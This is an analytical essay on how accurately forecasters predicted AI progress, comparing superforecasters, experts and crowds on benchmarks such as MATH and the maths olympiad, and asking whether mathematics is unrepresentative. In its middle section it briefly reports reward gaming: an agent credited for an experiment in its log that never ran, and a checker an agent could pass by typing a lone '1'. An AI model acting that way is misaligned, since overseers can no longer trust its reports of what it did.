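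The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. If 20 independent events each have a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. When none happens, a rule that gives every event a 0% chance gets a perfect score and beats even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. The rule loses this advantage if one of the events happens.

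AI in mathematics was unusual. The institute's summary gives no separate score for the rules on AI questions, but we can estimate their predictions. Before Minerva's release at the end of June 2022, the MATH record had been 6.9% for more than a year, so both rules would have predicted about 7% for 2024. After Minerva, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3%, which was at least 19 points too low. The domain experts' median of 80% was closer than either prediction.

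The trend rule gives a much higher forecast once Minerva's result is included. Extending the gain since March 2021 in a straight line gives an impossible 120% by June 2024, and extending it in log-odds gives about 98%. If the actual score was in the high eighties, as the tournament's percentages suggest, the log-odds forecast was about ten points too high, and the experts' median was too low by slightly less. The rule is not much of a guide, because a single result moved its forecast from 7% to 98%.

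There was no trend for the olympiad in 2022, so both rules would have predicted no gold medal. The superforecasters' 2.3% was hardly better. The simple rules performed well overall, but that is no reason to think they would have avoided the errors in mathematics.

Trend lines work better with a long, steady series. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), describes how the textbook writers Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. In 1995 they extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Simon and Newell had no such series, and their earlier chess forecast was wrong by three decades. The MATH benchmark was months old when Hypermind's contest began, so nobody could draw a similar line for it.

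### Superforecasters, experts and crowds

The domain experts in the tournament gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. How much this counts in the experts' favour again depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts gave the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the olympiad medal could come only with the other three outcomes, the experts gave the combined result 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of less than four.

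Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly the same accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

On the climate questions, too, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but there their medians were further from the truth. Specialists may simply be optimistic about their own subject. If so, their better results on AI came less from insight than from this general optimism, which happened to be more accurate on AI.

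Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a more recent survey in which superforecasters' median date for AI systems beating top human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people see them. But the superforecasters were judging progress in their own line of work, so their answers fit the same pattern of optimistic specialists.

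All these comparisons rest on small groups. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the tournament's question about general AI, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* warns that the number of AI experts was small. A superforecaster's record may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another.

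Among the open crowds, Hypermind's did worst, while Metaculus and the AI Digest survey did fairly well. Timing explains some of the difference, since Hypermind's worst forecasts came before Minerva and the other crowds' came after. But timing can't explain Hypermind's poor 2022 MMLU forecast, which came a month after a better one from Metaculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated, but that ranking depends mainly on two results from 2023, far too few to measure calibration.

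### A test that would settle it

A convincing test needs many questions, all chosen before anyone knows the answers and all scored. With 40 independent questions, calibrated forecasters would see 26 or more results above their medians about 4% of the time. Forecasters biased enough that 70% of results land above their medians would see this about 80% of the time. If the questions came in groups of four whose results always fell on the same side of the medians, the test would need 160 questions to be as informative.

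Organisers could reduce this dependence by including obscure benchmarks as well as famous ones, and by spreading deadlines over several years so that one new method couldn't determine most of the outcomes. They should publish the scores of simple rules separately for each field. They would also need full probability distributions from every forecaster to separate bias from overconfidence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would produce results quickly, but some questions should have longer deadlines, because the Metaculus crowd of 2022 underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark three years ahead but not one year ahead. The 2022 tournament includes some longer-term questions, and its next group of questions resolves in 2030.

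A partial answer could come sooner. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that their respondents expected AI to reach many of the survey's 32 milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. That decade is now over, and repeating Zhang and colleagues' count would show whether AI has reached as many milestones as researchers expected by 2026. The count would also cover milestones that are late without anyone having noticed.

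## Whether mathematics is an unrepresentative domain

Forecasters could have been wrong about mathematics and still have judged AI's progress in other fields correctly. Hilton's argument for treating mathematics as a special case depends mainly on automatic checking. A fuller version has four premises:

1. A program can check an answer or a formal proof at almost no cost.
2. The problems are self-contained, and there are a great many with known answers.
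3. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times in quick succession, because it needs no equipment and no reply from anyone.
4. AI companies have invested heavily in mathematics.

If these features made progress in mathematics unusually fast, the forecasts that underestimated it are a poor guide to forecasts in other fields. On the fourth point, Mint attributes the models' improvement partly to the companies' use of mathematics in training.

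### How far other fields share these features

The premises are largely true of mathematics, but they make it unusual only if other fields lack the same features. The table roughly compares mathematics with five other fields.

| Field | Cheap checking | Many self-contained problems | Quick attempts | Heavy investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly, by running tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber tasks | Yes, in competitions | Some | Yes, in simulation | Unclear |
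| Laboratory science | Only for written questions | Only written questions | No | Unclear |
| Computer use | With a purpose-built checker | Expensive to make | Mostly | Probably |
| Everyday logistics | Rarely | No | No | Unclear |

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a collection of training problems from six fields and checked answers differently depending on the field. In programming, they ran the model's code and rewarded it only if it passed every test. In science, where a correct answer can take many forms, they used a second, small language model to judge whether the answer matched the reference. These were still written questions with known answers. When an AI agent does research, somebody also has to establish what it did. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that this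 is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability. It gives the example of an agent being rewarded for an experiment that appears in its log but never took place.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found more usable public problems in mathematics than in programming or science. They started with about 162,000 mathematics problems and kept 54,400 after removing duplicates, faulty items and problems of unsuitable difficulty. They kept 18,100 of 32,100 programming problems, but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. They filtered science more strictly because the questions and the checker were less reliable.

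Developers can also manufacture problems, and *UI-Mate* (2026) describes how to do this for computer use. Each task needs a starting state, a finished state and a checker, a program that scores the first state 0 and the second 1. Suppose the task is to add page numbers to a document. A checker that looks only for a number at the foot of the first page would meet this requirement, but it would also reward an agent for typing a single "1" there. The developers therefore added a second stage, which tests whether each checker captures the instruction.

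An AI can get feedback faster in mathematics than in many other fields. DeepSeek's training method had the model answer each question 16 times and compared the results. An AI can't organise the same wedding 16 times, and an experiment on living cells takes days however fast the model works. Learning on the job could make up for this, but current systems may be bad at it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that results from a new benchmark built around a complex board game suggest AI struggles to learn from experience.

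**Investment.** This premise is hard to separate from the other three, because companies invest where training works. Anthropic's models provide some evidence that investment matters by itself. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the models' results in these two fields with their general level. Anthropic's priorities can probably explain the difference, but checking can't, since programs can check answers in both fields. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the recent Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level.

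Answers that a program can check, plentiful data and quick attempts do not guarantee fast progress. Adversarial CIFAR-10, a benchmark in the 2021 Hypermind contest, has all three features. It tests whether a system can recognise small pictures altered to fool it, and progress on it was slower than the crowd had forecast.

Coding and cyber tasks closely resemble mathematics, computer use resembles it somewhat, and laboratory science and logistics hardly resemble it at all. If these features explain why forecasts for mathematics were too low, forecasts for coding and cyber tasks should also have been too low, and forecasts for logistics should have been about right.

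### Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

Mathematics could still be a good guide to other fields if the skills a model learns there carry over. Researchers have tested this by training models only on mathematics and measuring how their other abilities change.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first evaluated more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently than models trained to imitate written solutions. Because the models also differed in size, design and training data, the researchers then trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B, separately with each method on the same mathematics problems.

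Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition papers rose from 13.0% to 52.0% with imitation and to 55.7% with reinforcement learning. But imitation cut its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0%. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's programming and its answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

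The largest gain outside mathematics was on a planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Most of this gain was probably an artefact. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems and measured 54.3% before training and 66.1% after. The two teams' scores for the trained model are similar, but the first team's score for the untrained model is much lower. The untrained model may not have given its answers in the form that the first team's test expected.

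This greatly affects the headline result. Huan and colleagues' transfer index is the average relative gain on other reasoning tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, multiplied by 100. They report 79.6 for reinforcement learning, but the index would have been about 14 if the planning score had started at 54.3%. The index is also unreliable when the gain in mathematics is small. The highest value in the experiment, 741.5, came from a version trained by imitation that had improved only modestly at mathematics.

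The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics in this experiment and three others. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Experiment | Model | MATH500 | Programming | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 87.8 | 29.7 → 40.6 | 42.6 → 57.7 | 69.2 → 70.0 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 75.5 → 87.4 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
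| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 80.9 → 82.9 | 30.5 → 30.8 | 38.1 → 35.9 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 71.6 → 79.8 | 58.5 → 82.9 | 43.4 → 43.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 → 76.0 | 67.5 → 60.6 | – | – |

The rows don't all use the same programming test, so only the first three are comparable in that column. Even there, the results depend on the model. Training on mathematics lowered the Qwen model's score on a test of using software tools from 30.9% to 22.7%, but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%. Gemma's result is weak evidence about transfer, though, because the training barely improved its mathematics.

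The fall in programming in the last row may also be misleading. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, averaged two tests of short programming tasks. One score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, and the other fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. A model that had lost the ability to program would probably have done worse on both. The team found that small changes in how a test presents its questions can sharply lower scores, so a problem with format is at least as likely as a loss of ability. They also report that the average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but most of that gain came from one test on which the base model scored only 0.27%, and training on code raised the score on that test even more.

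In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from chat to mathematics. They trained one copy of a small model on mathematics with automatic checking and another on ordinary chat requests. A second model, trained on human preferences, rewarded the chat responses without access to correct answers. The chat copy scored 79.2% on MATH500, almost the same as the mathematics copy's 79.8%, and the two scored nearly the same on a programming test. In open-ended conversation, the chat copy won 61.2% of its comparisons and the mathematics copy won 29.9%.

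So automatic checking was not necessary for most of this gain in mathematics, which counts against the first premise. It helped a little on the harder AIME problems, where the scores were 14.3% with it and 11.7% without it. Both scores are so low that we can't tell from the experiment whether human preferences could have trained a model to olympiad standard.

Other experiments suggest that training in other fields helps mathematics more than training in mathematics helps those fields. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on 3,000 examples from one field at a time, mathematics, programming and science improved even when the examples came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables improved much only when the model trained on those tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller model. All four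 kinds of training data improved its mathematics, but training in other fields hardly improved its logic and puzzle skills. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text had already included a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so a little further training of any kind brought out abilities they already had.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues have a theory of why transfer is so uneven. They propose that a model can approach a problem with several strategies, and that training makes the ones that worked on the training problems more likely. Suppose a base model facing a new kind of problem uses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. In an idealised case, training on mathematics eliminates C and keeps A and B in their old proportions. The success rate then rises from 20% to 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, if only A solves the new problem, but falls from 50% to zero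 if only C does. The team's data are broadly consistent with this theory. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a sample of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

These experiments make it likely that some gains in mathematics transfer to programming and written science questions, at least in the Qwen models. They give much less reason to expect transfer to using tools or following instructions, and none tested laboratory work or logistics. They also used far smaller models and much less training than the leading companies do.

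### What a common factor shows

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which predicts most of the individual results well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounts for about half the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark, so models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming and science.

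The second sum is barely distinguishable from noise. It rises with a model's scores on long computer tasks and falls with its scores on vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. There may be one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. In the first case, rapid progress in mathematics would be a sign of rapid progress elsewhere. In the second, each field would improve only as fast as companies paid for it. Claude's profile and developers' spending on training data for particular industries are both slight evidence for the second explanation.

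Neither explanation implies that all fields improve at the same pace. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% on a mathematics test and 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% on a test of organising events. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though scores rose by 80 percentage points in mathematics and only 3 in organising events.

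In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These figures partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so including models from many years makes every pair of benchmarks look closely related.

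Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these can't show which field is improving faster. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each index to the level of the general one. If a model has a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, it does as well at mathematics as we would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The two indices could rise at the same rate even if one field were progressing twice as fast.

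Studies disagree on the number of common factors. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that three studies found three, one and two factors respectively, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent everything AI might do. None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's analysis resembles planning a party or running an experiment.

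Changes over time are better evidence about pace. Epoch AI compared trends and found a speed-up on software tasks as well as in mathematics. It estimates that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

### Forecast errors in other fields

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made forecasts for the end of 2025 on several subjects besides mathematics. The table shows the results and the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained each outcome.

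| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
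| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the starting values are those after OpenAI's o3 announcement. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result up from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the last figure in that row may refer to the old result.

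These errors don't follow the pattern the four premises imply. Of these fields, coding most resembles mathematics, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, by 0.55 in log-odds. The Cybench forecast fits the pattern better, as it was too low by 1.03. But computer use has fewer of the favourable features, and its forecast was also too low, by 0.57. These results come from only one group of forecasters and one year, so they can't rule the argument out, but they give it little support.

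Many respondents who overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified thought that reasoning models suited it, that companies were working hard to raise their scores, and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb. The Epoch AI analyst thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the score stopped at about 81%. All the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median forecast for a single model. On Cybench, some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because proof of hacking skill would attract scrutiny. They were wrong about what companies would publish, which is unrelated to whether a program can check the tasks.

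The forecasts for revenue were the least accurate, partly because the starting value used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, so revenue grew about 4.8 times in 2025. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting value. Customers pay for many kinds of work, most of which no program checks. Revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as ability, but this error suggests that even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how useful AI would become outside mathematics, unless coding accounted for nearly all the growth.

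The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of how much its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents doubted that a model could give useful help to people without expert training. The rating is the company's own judgement and concerns advice, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can do laboratory work.

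In the 2021 contest, too, the crowd underestimated progress on some tests outside mathematics and overestimated it on others. By June 2022, the best score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, was about 68%, while the crowd had forecast 57.1%. Progress in recognising actions in short videos was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress on the altered pictures was slower. A program can check the answers on all three tests, so automatic checking can't explain why the errors differed.

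### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Of the predictions discussed here, only Cotra's directly compare mathematics with everyday logistics. In January 2026 she chose two milestones in each of five areas, giving the easier one about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the harder one about 20%. She reviewed the predictions as of 13 August in a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Given about 80% | By August | Given about 20% | By August |
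|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a game such as Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | No |
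| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably | Make a story game as good as an admired one | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably |

Cotra concluded that AI progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a little ahead in games and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

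Her ranking of the five areas supports the special-domain reading, but only weakly. Mathematics and game playing differ by one milestone, the paper, and whether AI met it is disputed. AI agents had found formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain such results well enough to write the paper. She judged that AI had met the prediction "in spirit". OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts in October have since strengthened her case. Even if we count both mathematics milestones as met, a forecaster whose probabilities were right would see both met up to a fifth of the time.

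Her probabilities also imply that about five of the ten milestones should happen by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By August, with more than a third of the year left, two had clearly happened, one more probably had, and another two were arguable or unclear. This fits both her original forecasts and somewhat faster progress.

The logistics results are harder to interpret than they look, because the two AI models Cotra used to help her judge the milestones disagreed about the child's party. One model's answer was that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone reporting it, and the other's was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second answer, but she suspected that an agent might manage a party if somebody set it up more carefully and spent more on computation than would be worthwhile for a child's party. The wedding result is clearer, because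 she was sure she would have heard if an AI had organised one. She also expected agents' poor reliability and judgement to be serious handicaps in a project of that size.

### The tasks that are hard to score

Cotra noted that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same problem affects most of the evidence about other fields. A task that a program can check makes a good training problem and also a good forecasting question, because nobody can argue about the result. Benchmarks therefore overrepresent the kind of work at which we'd expect AI to improve fastest.

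The objection weakens the general-lag reading more than the special-domain reading. Forecasters also underestimated AI on Cybench and OSWorld, so their errors were not confined to mathematics, but a program can score the tasks in both benchmarks. These results therefore don't show whether forecasters also underestimate AI at work that needs a human judge. Revenue is the best evidence that they do, but it measures that work only indirectly.

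The view that mathematics is a special domain also has a measurement problem. The claim that AI is improving slowly at logistics relies largely on a lack of reported successes, and people report new benchmark records far more reliably than they report that an AI organized a party well. Some of the apparent gap between mathematics and everyday work could therefore come from differences in reporting. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because companies would have a strong incentive to advertise an agent that could plan a wedding.

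A question that is easy to score can still be hard to forecast, as the crowd's error on MATH in 2021 shows. In the AI Digest survey, however, respondents did better on benchmarks than on AI's wider effects. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on those questions. If that is the main reason, forecast errors should be larger for hard-to-score work than for mathematics, but not necessarily in the same direction.

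Human judges could provide some of the missing data. Each year, organisers could give the best available AI agents the same budget, guest list and dietary restrictions, and ask parents to grade the parties without knowing who planned them. Forecasters could predict the grades, as they now predict benchmark scores. A few years of such results would be better evidence about logistics than one observer's review of two milestones.

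## How forecasts should be adjusted

Any method that raises forecasts will look good if it is tested only on past underestimates. A fair test also has to include cases where people expected too much progress.

### Extending a trend in log-odds

This method converts past scores to log-odds, extends the line through them, and converts the result back to a percentage, which can never exceed 100%. The table compares this forecast with one made by extending a straight line through the same two scores. The MATH and MMLU scores are the ones Steinhardt had in July 2022, when he wrote *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

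| Scores used | Forecast for | Straight line | Log-odds line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, March 2021 and June 2022 | June 2023 | 85% | 88% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, July 2020 and March 2022 | June 2023 | 85% | 81% | 86.4% |
| miniF2F, September 2021 and end of 2023 | April 2025 | 64% | 64% | 80.7% |
| PutnamBench, July 2024 and July 2025 | January 2026 | 10% | 34% | 99.4% |

The log-odds line did clearly better only on PutnamBench, where it was still about 65 points too low. On MATH it overestimated progress by even more than the straight line did. The two MATH scores came from before and after Minerva's jump, so both lines projected progress continuing at the speed of the jump. Choosing the right scale matters less than having more than two data points.

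*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so results on older tests can help to forecast scores on a new one that has few results of its own. That would have been useful in 2021, when MATH was only months old. But the method would probably still have missed Minerva's score, because a trend in general capability would not have accounted for Minerva's extra training on mathematical text or its use of majority voting.

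### Studying earlier benchmarks

In 2022, Steinhardt and his students drew on the history of older benchmarks and assumed that progress on MATH would slow to 60% of its earlier pace. That assumption brought their forecast for June 2023 close to the actual result.

They treated MMLU differently because it had a longer record of steady gains. They assumed scores would rise at 75% of the earlier pace, or 10.8 points over the year. This gave a forecast of 85%, starting from 74.2%, the score they thought a model could reach by combining the strengths of two existing ones. Assuming no slowdown would have given 89%. The actual score, 86.4%, was slightly closer to the lower figure, so expecting a slowdown made the one-year forecasts more accurate on both tests. Over three years it made forecasts less accurate, since the Metaculus crowd also expected progress on MATH to slow and its forecast for 2025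 was too low.

The reader who criticised the 2021 forecasts wanted to use precedents in the opposite way, to warn of early jumps. His example was LAMBADA, whose record rose by 2.50 in log-odds within a year. The same rise from MATH's starting score of 6.9% gives about 47%, close to Minerva's 50.3%. But a forecaster who applied it to miniF2F in September 2021 would have predicted 83% a year later, and the best listed score was still only 51.2% more than two years later. One precedent can show that a jump is possible, but to estimate how probable it is, forecasters must also consider the benchmarks that didn't jump.

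### Listing improvements and leaving room for others

Steinhardt recommends listing the known ways to raise a score and then reserving some weight for "other". His MMLU forecast shows why. He forecast that the improvements he listed, such as calculators and better step-by-step reasoning, would raise the starting score of 74.2% by about 5 points, to 79%. The actual result was 7 points higher than that, mainly because GPT-4 was a bigger and better-trained general model.

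Adding 7 points for unlisted improvements would have corrected that estimate. The same addition would have raised his list-based estimate for MATH from 71% to 78%, turning a good forecast into a clear overestimate. Forecasters should therefore allow for unlisted improvements mostly by putting more probability in the upper tail, and should change the median only slightly.

Mixing scenarios lets forecasters raise their probability of a very high score without moving their median much. Lifland wanted to submit a mixture to Hypermind's contest in 2021, but the interface didn't allow it. Suppose an entrant in that contest gave a 0.1% chance to a MATH score of 50% or more by June 2022. She then moves 20% of her probability to a scenario in which someone finds a much better method, and within that scenario she gives a one-in-three chance to a score that high. Her total probability of such a score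 rises to about 7%, but her median moves only to about the 62nd percentile of her old distribution, which still has 80% of the weight.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the mixture lowers her score by ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, if there is no breakthrough, and raises it by ln(67), or 4.2, if the result is 50% or more. The mixture therefore raises her score on average if such a jump happens more often than about one time in 20.

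Widening every forecast interval would be a mistake, however. Epoch AI found that respondents' 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey contained the result 86% to 87% of the time on three of the five benchmarks. Wider intervals would have made those forecasts worse, though they would have improved the forecasts of AI companies' revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

### Updating often

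Steinhardt urged machine learning researchers to register new forecasts every year so they could learn from their errors. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament benefited from a second round within months, because many of them seem not to have known about Minerva during the first.

Frequent updating doesn't guarantee accuracy. Manifold's traders could revise their price at any time, yet just before the 2025 olympiad they gave AI only a 45% chance of winning a gold medal. Forecasters can also react too strongly to news. After OpenAI announced o3, the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath went from too low to too high.

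Forecasters can write down beforehand how far each possible result should move their forecast. This makes it harder to overreact to a dramatic announcement or dismiss a disappointing one.

### A 10% forecast under each reading

A forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI will gain some ability within two years. The ability could be proving a certain class of theorems, where a program can check the result, or organising a conference well, where no program can. The adjusted figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how large the corrections should be.

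| Reading | Adjustment | Theorems | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lag | Triple the odds for both | 25% | 25% |
| Special domain | Triple the odds for mathematics only | 25% | 10% |
| Few surprises | Reduce the log-odds by a fifth, towards zero | 15% | 15% |

A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and tripling them gives 3 to 9, or 25%. The adjustment for few surprises is meant for a forecaster who is overconfident rather than biased. It shrinks her log-odds by a fifth, from −2.20 to −1.76, which raises the 10% to about 15%. Both corrections raise a 10% forecast, but they move a confident forecast of success in opposite directions. Tripling the odds raises 90% to 96%, while shrinking the log-odds lowers it to 85%.

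Tripling the odds would have improved the olympiad forecasts overall, but this doesn't test the adjustment, because the factor of three was chosen with knowledge of the results. The domain experts' 8.6% for a gold medal becomes 22%, which improves their Brier score from 0.84 to 0.61. Christiano's 4% for the hardest problem becomes 11%, and since that event didn't happen, his score gets worse, but only by about 0.01. On a fairer set of questions, the adjustment would have made the forecasts worse. The researchers surveyed in 2016 already expected nearly four of their milestones to be reached by January 2022, and only two were, so tripling their odds would have increased the error.

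The Brier score (lower is better) can also show how much over-correction worsens forecasts in general. The next table gives the forecaster's average score over many questions to which she gives the same probability.

| Stated probability | If 10% of the events happen | If 25% of the events happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| 15% | 0.093 | 0.198 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 0.188 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

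If her original 10% was right, raising it to 25% makes her average score a quarter worse. Raising it to 50%, as someone might after a string of shocking announcements, makes it almost three times as bad. In each column, the penalty for a wrong probability is (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the true frequency. Raising a sound forecast from 10% to 25% therefore carries the same penalty as failing to raise a biased forecast that is 15 percentage points too low.

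If the forecaster finds the three readings equally plausible, she minimises her expected penalty by averaging their figures, which gives about 22% for the theorems and 17% for the conference. If she found Hilton's argument about automatic checking more convincing, she would put the two probabilities further apart.

### From mathematics to long-range timelines

A surprise in mathematics might also change estimates of when AI will transform the whole economy. Christiano, unusually, said in advance how much it should change his. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI (usually defined as AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040. He wrote that an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 might raise this to 40%, because it would suggest that powerful AI was technically possible sooner. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff",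 a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%, because engineering effort, more than the slow growth of models, would then seem to be limiting progress.

A rise from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so Christiano was treating a gold medal as twice as likely in a world on course for transformative AI by 2040 as in one that wasn't. He also said the change should be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his rule the 2025 result justified an estimate below 40%.

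Part of the change should also have come before the medal. He gave gold an 8% chance, so his figures are consistent only if no gold by 2025 would have lowered his 25% to about 24%. His estimate for 2040 should have risen as gold became more likely. At Manifold's price of 45% just before the 2025 contest, it would have been about 31% (0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 24%), so the medal itself should have added at most nine points. Epoch AI similarly argued that the gold medals showed little new capability, since Google had announced in May that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a "medium-hard" problem from that year's US olympiad.

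Christiano doesn't seem to have published a new figure for 2040 since the gold medal. Shortly before the contest, in a comment under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He gave two other reasons for his low forecast: people tend to overestimate how hard tasks are in their own field, and Yudkowsky had picked the question on which the two disagreed most. Such a question is more likely than most to expose an error, so the miss is weaker evidence about the rest of Christiano's views.

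In 2023, people already disagreed about how far olympiad mathematics is from transformative research. The post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* announced a bet at even odds and argued that once AI beat humans at mathematics, people would have no other fundamental advantage. A commenter who appears to be Christiano thought the remaining gap was real but could be closed. He would have been surprised if closing it took more than 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, together with a serious effort to build data and feedback for particular research tasks. He added that a gold medal in 2023 would have led him to expect transformative AI well before 2030.

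Others in the discussion thought a medal would mean much less. One argued that proof checkers let AI learn mathematics through pure self-play, so success there needn't indicate broad ability. Another pointed out that machines have often acquired skills without the general intelligence those skills seem to require in people. The 2023 estimate depended on somebody building suitable data and feedback for research, which Hilton expects to be slow and expensive.

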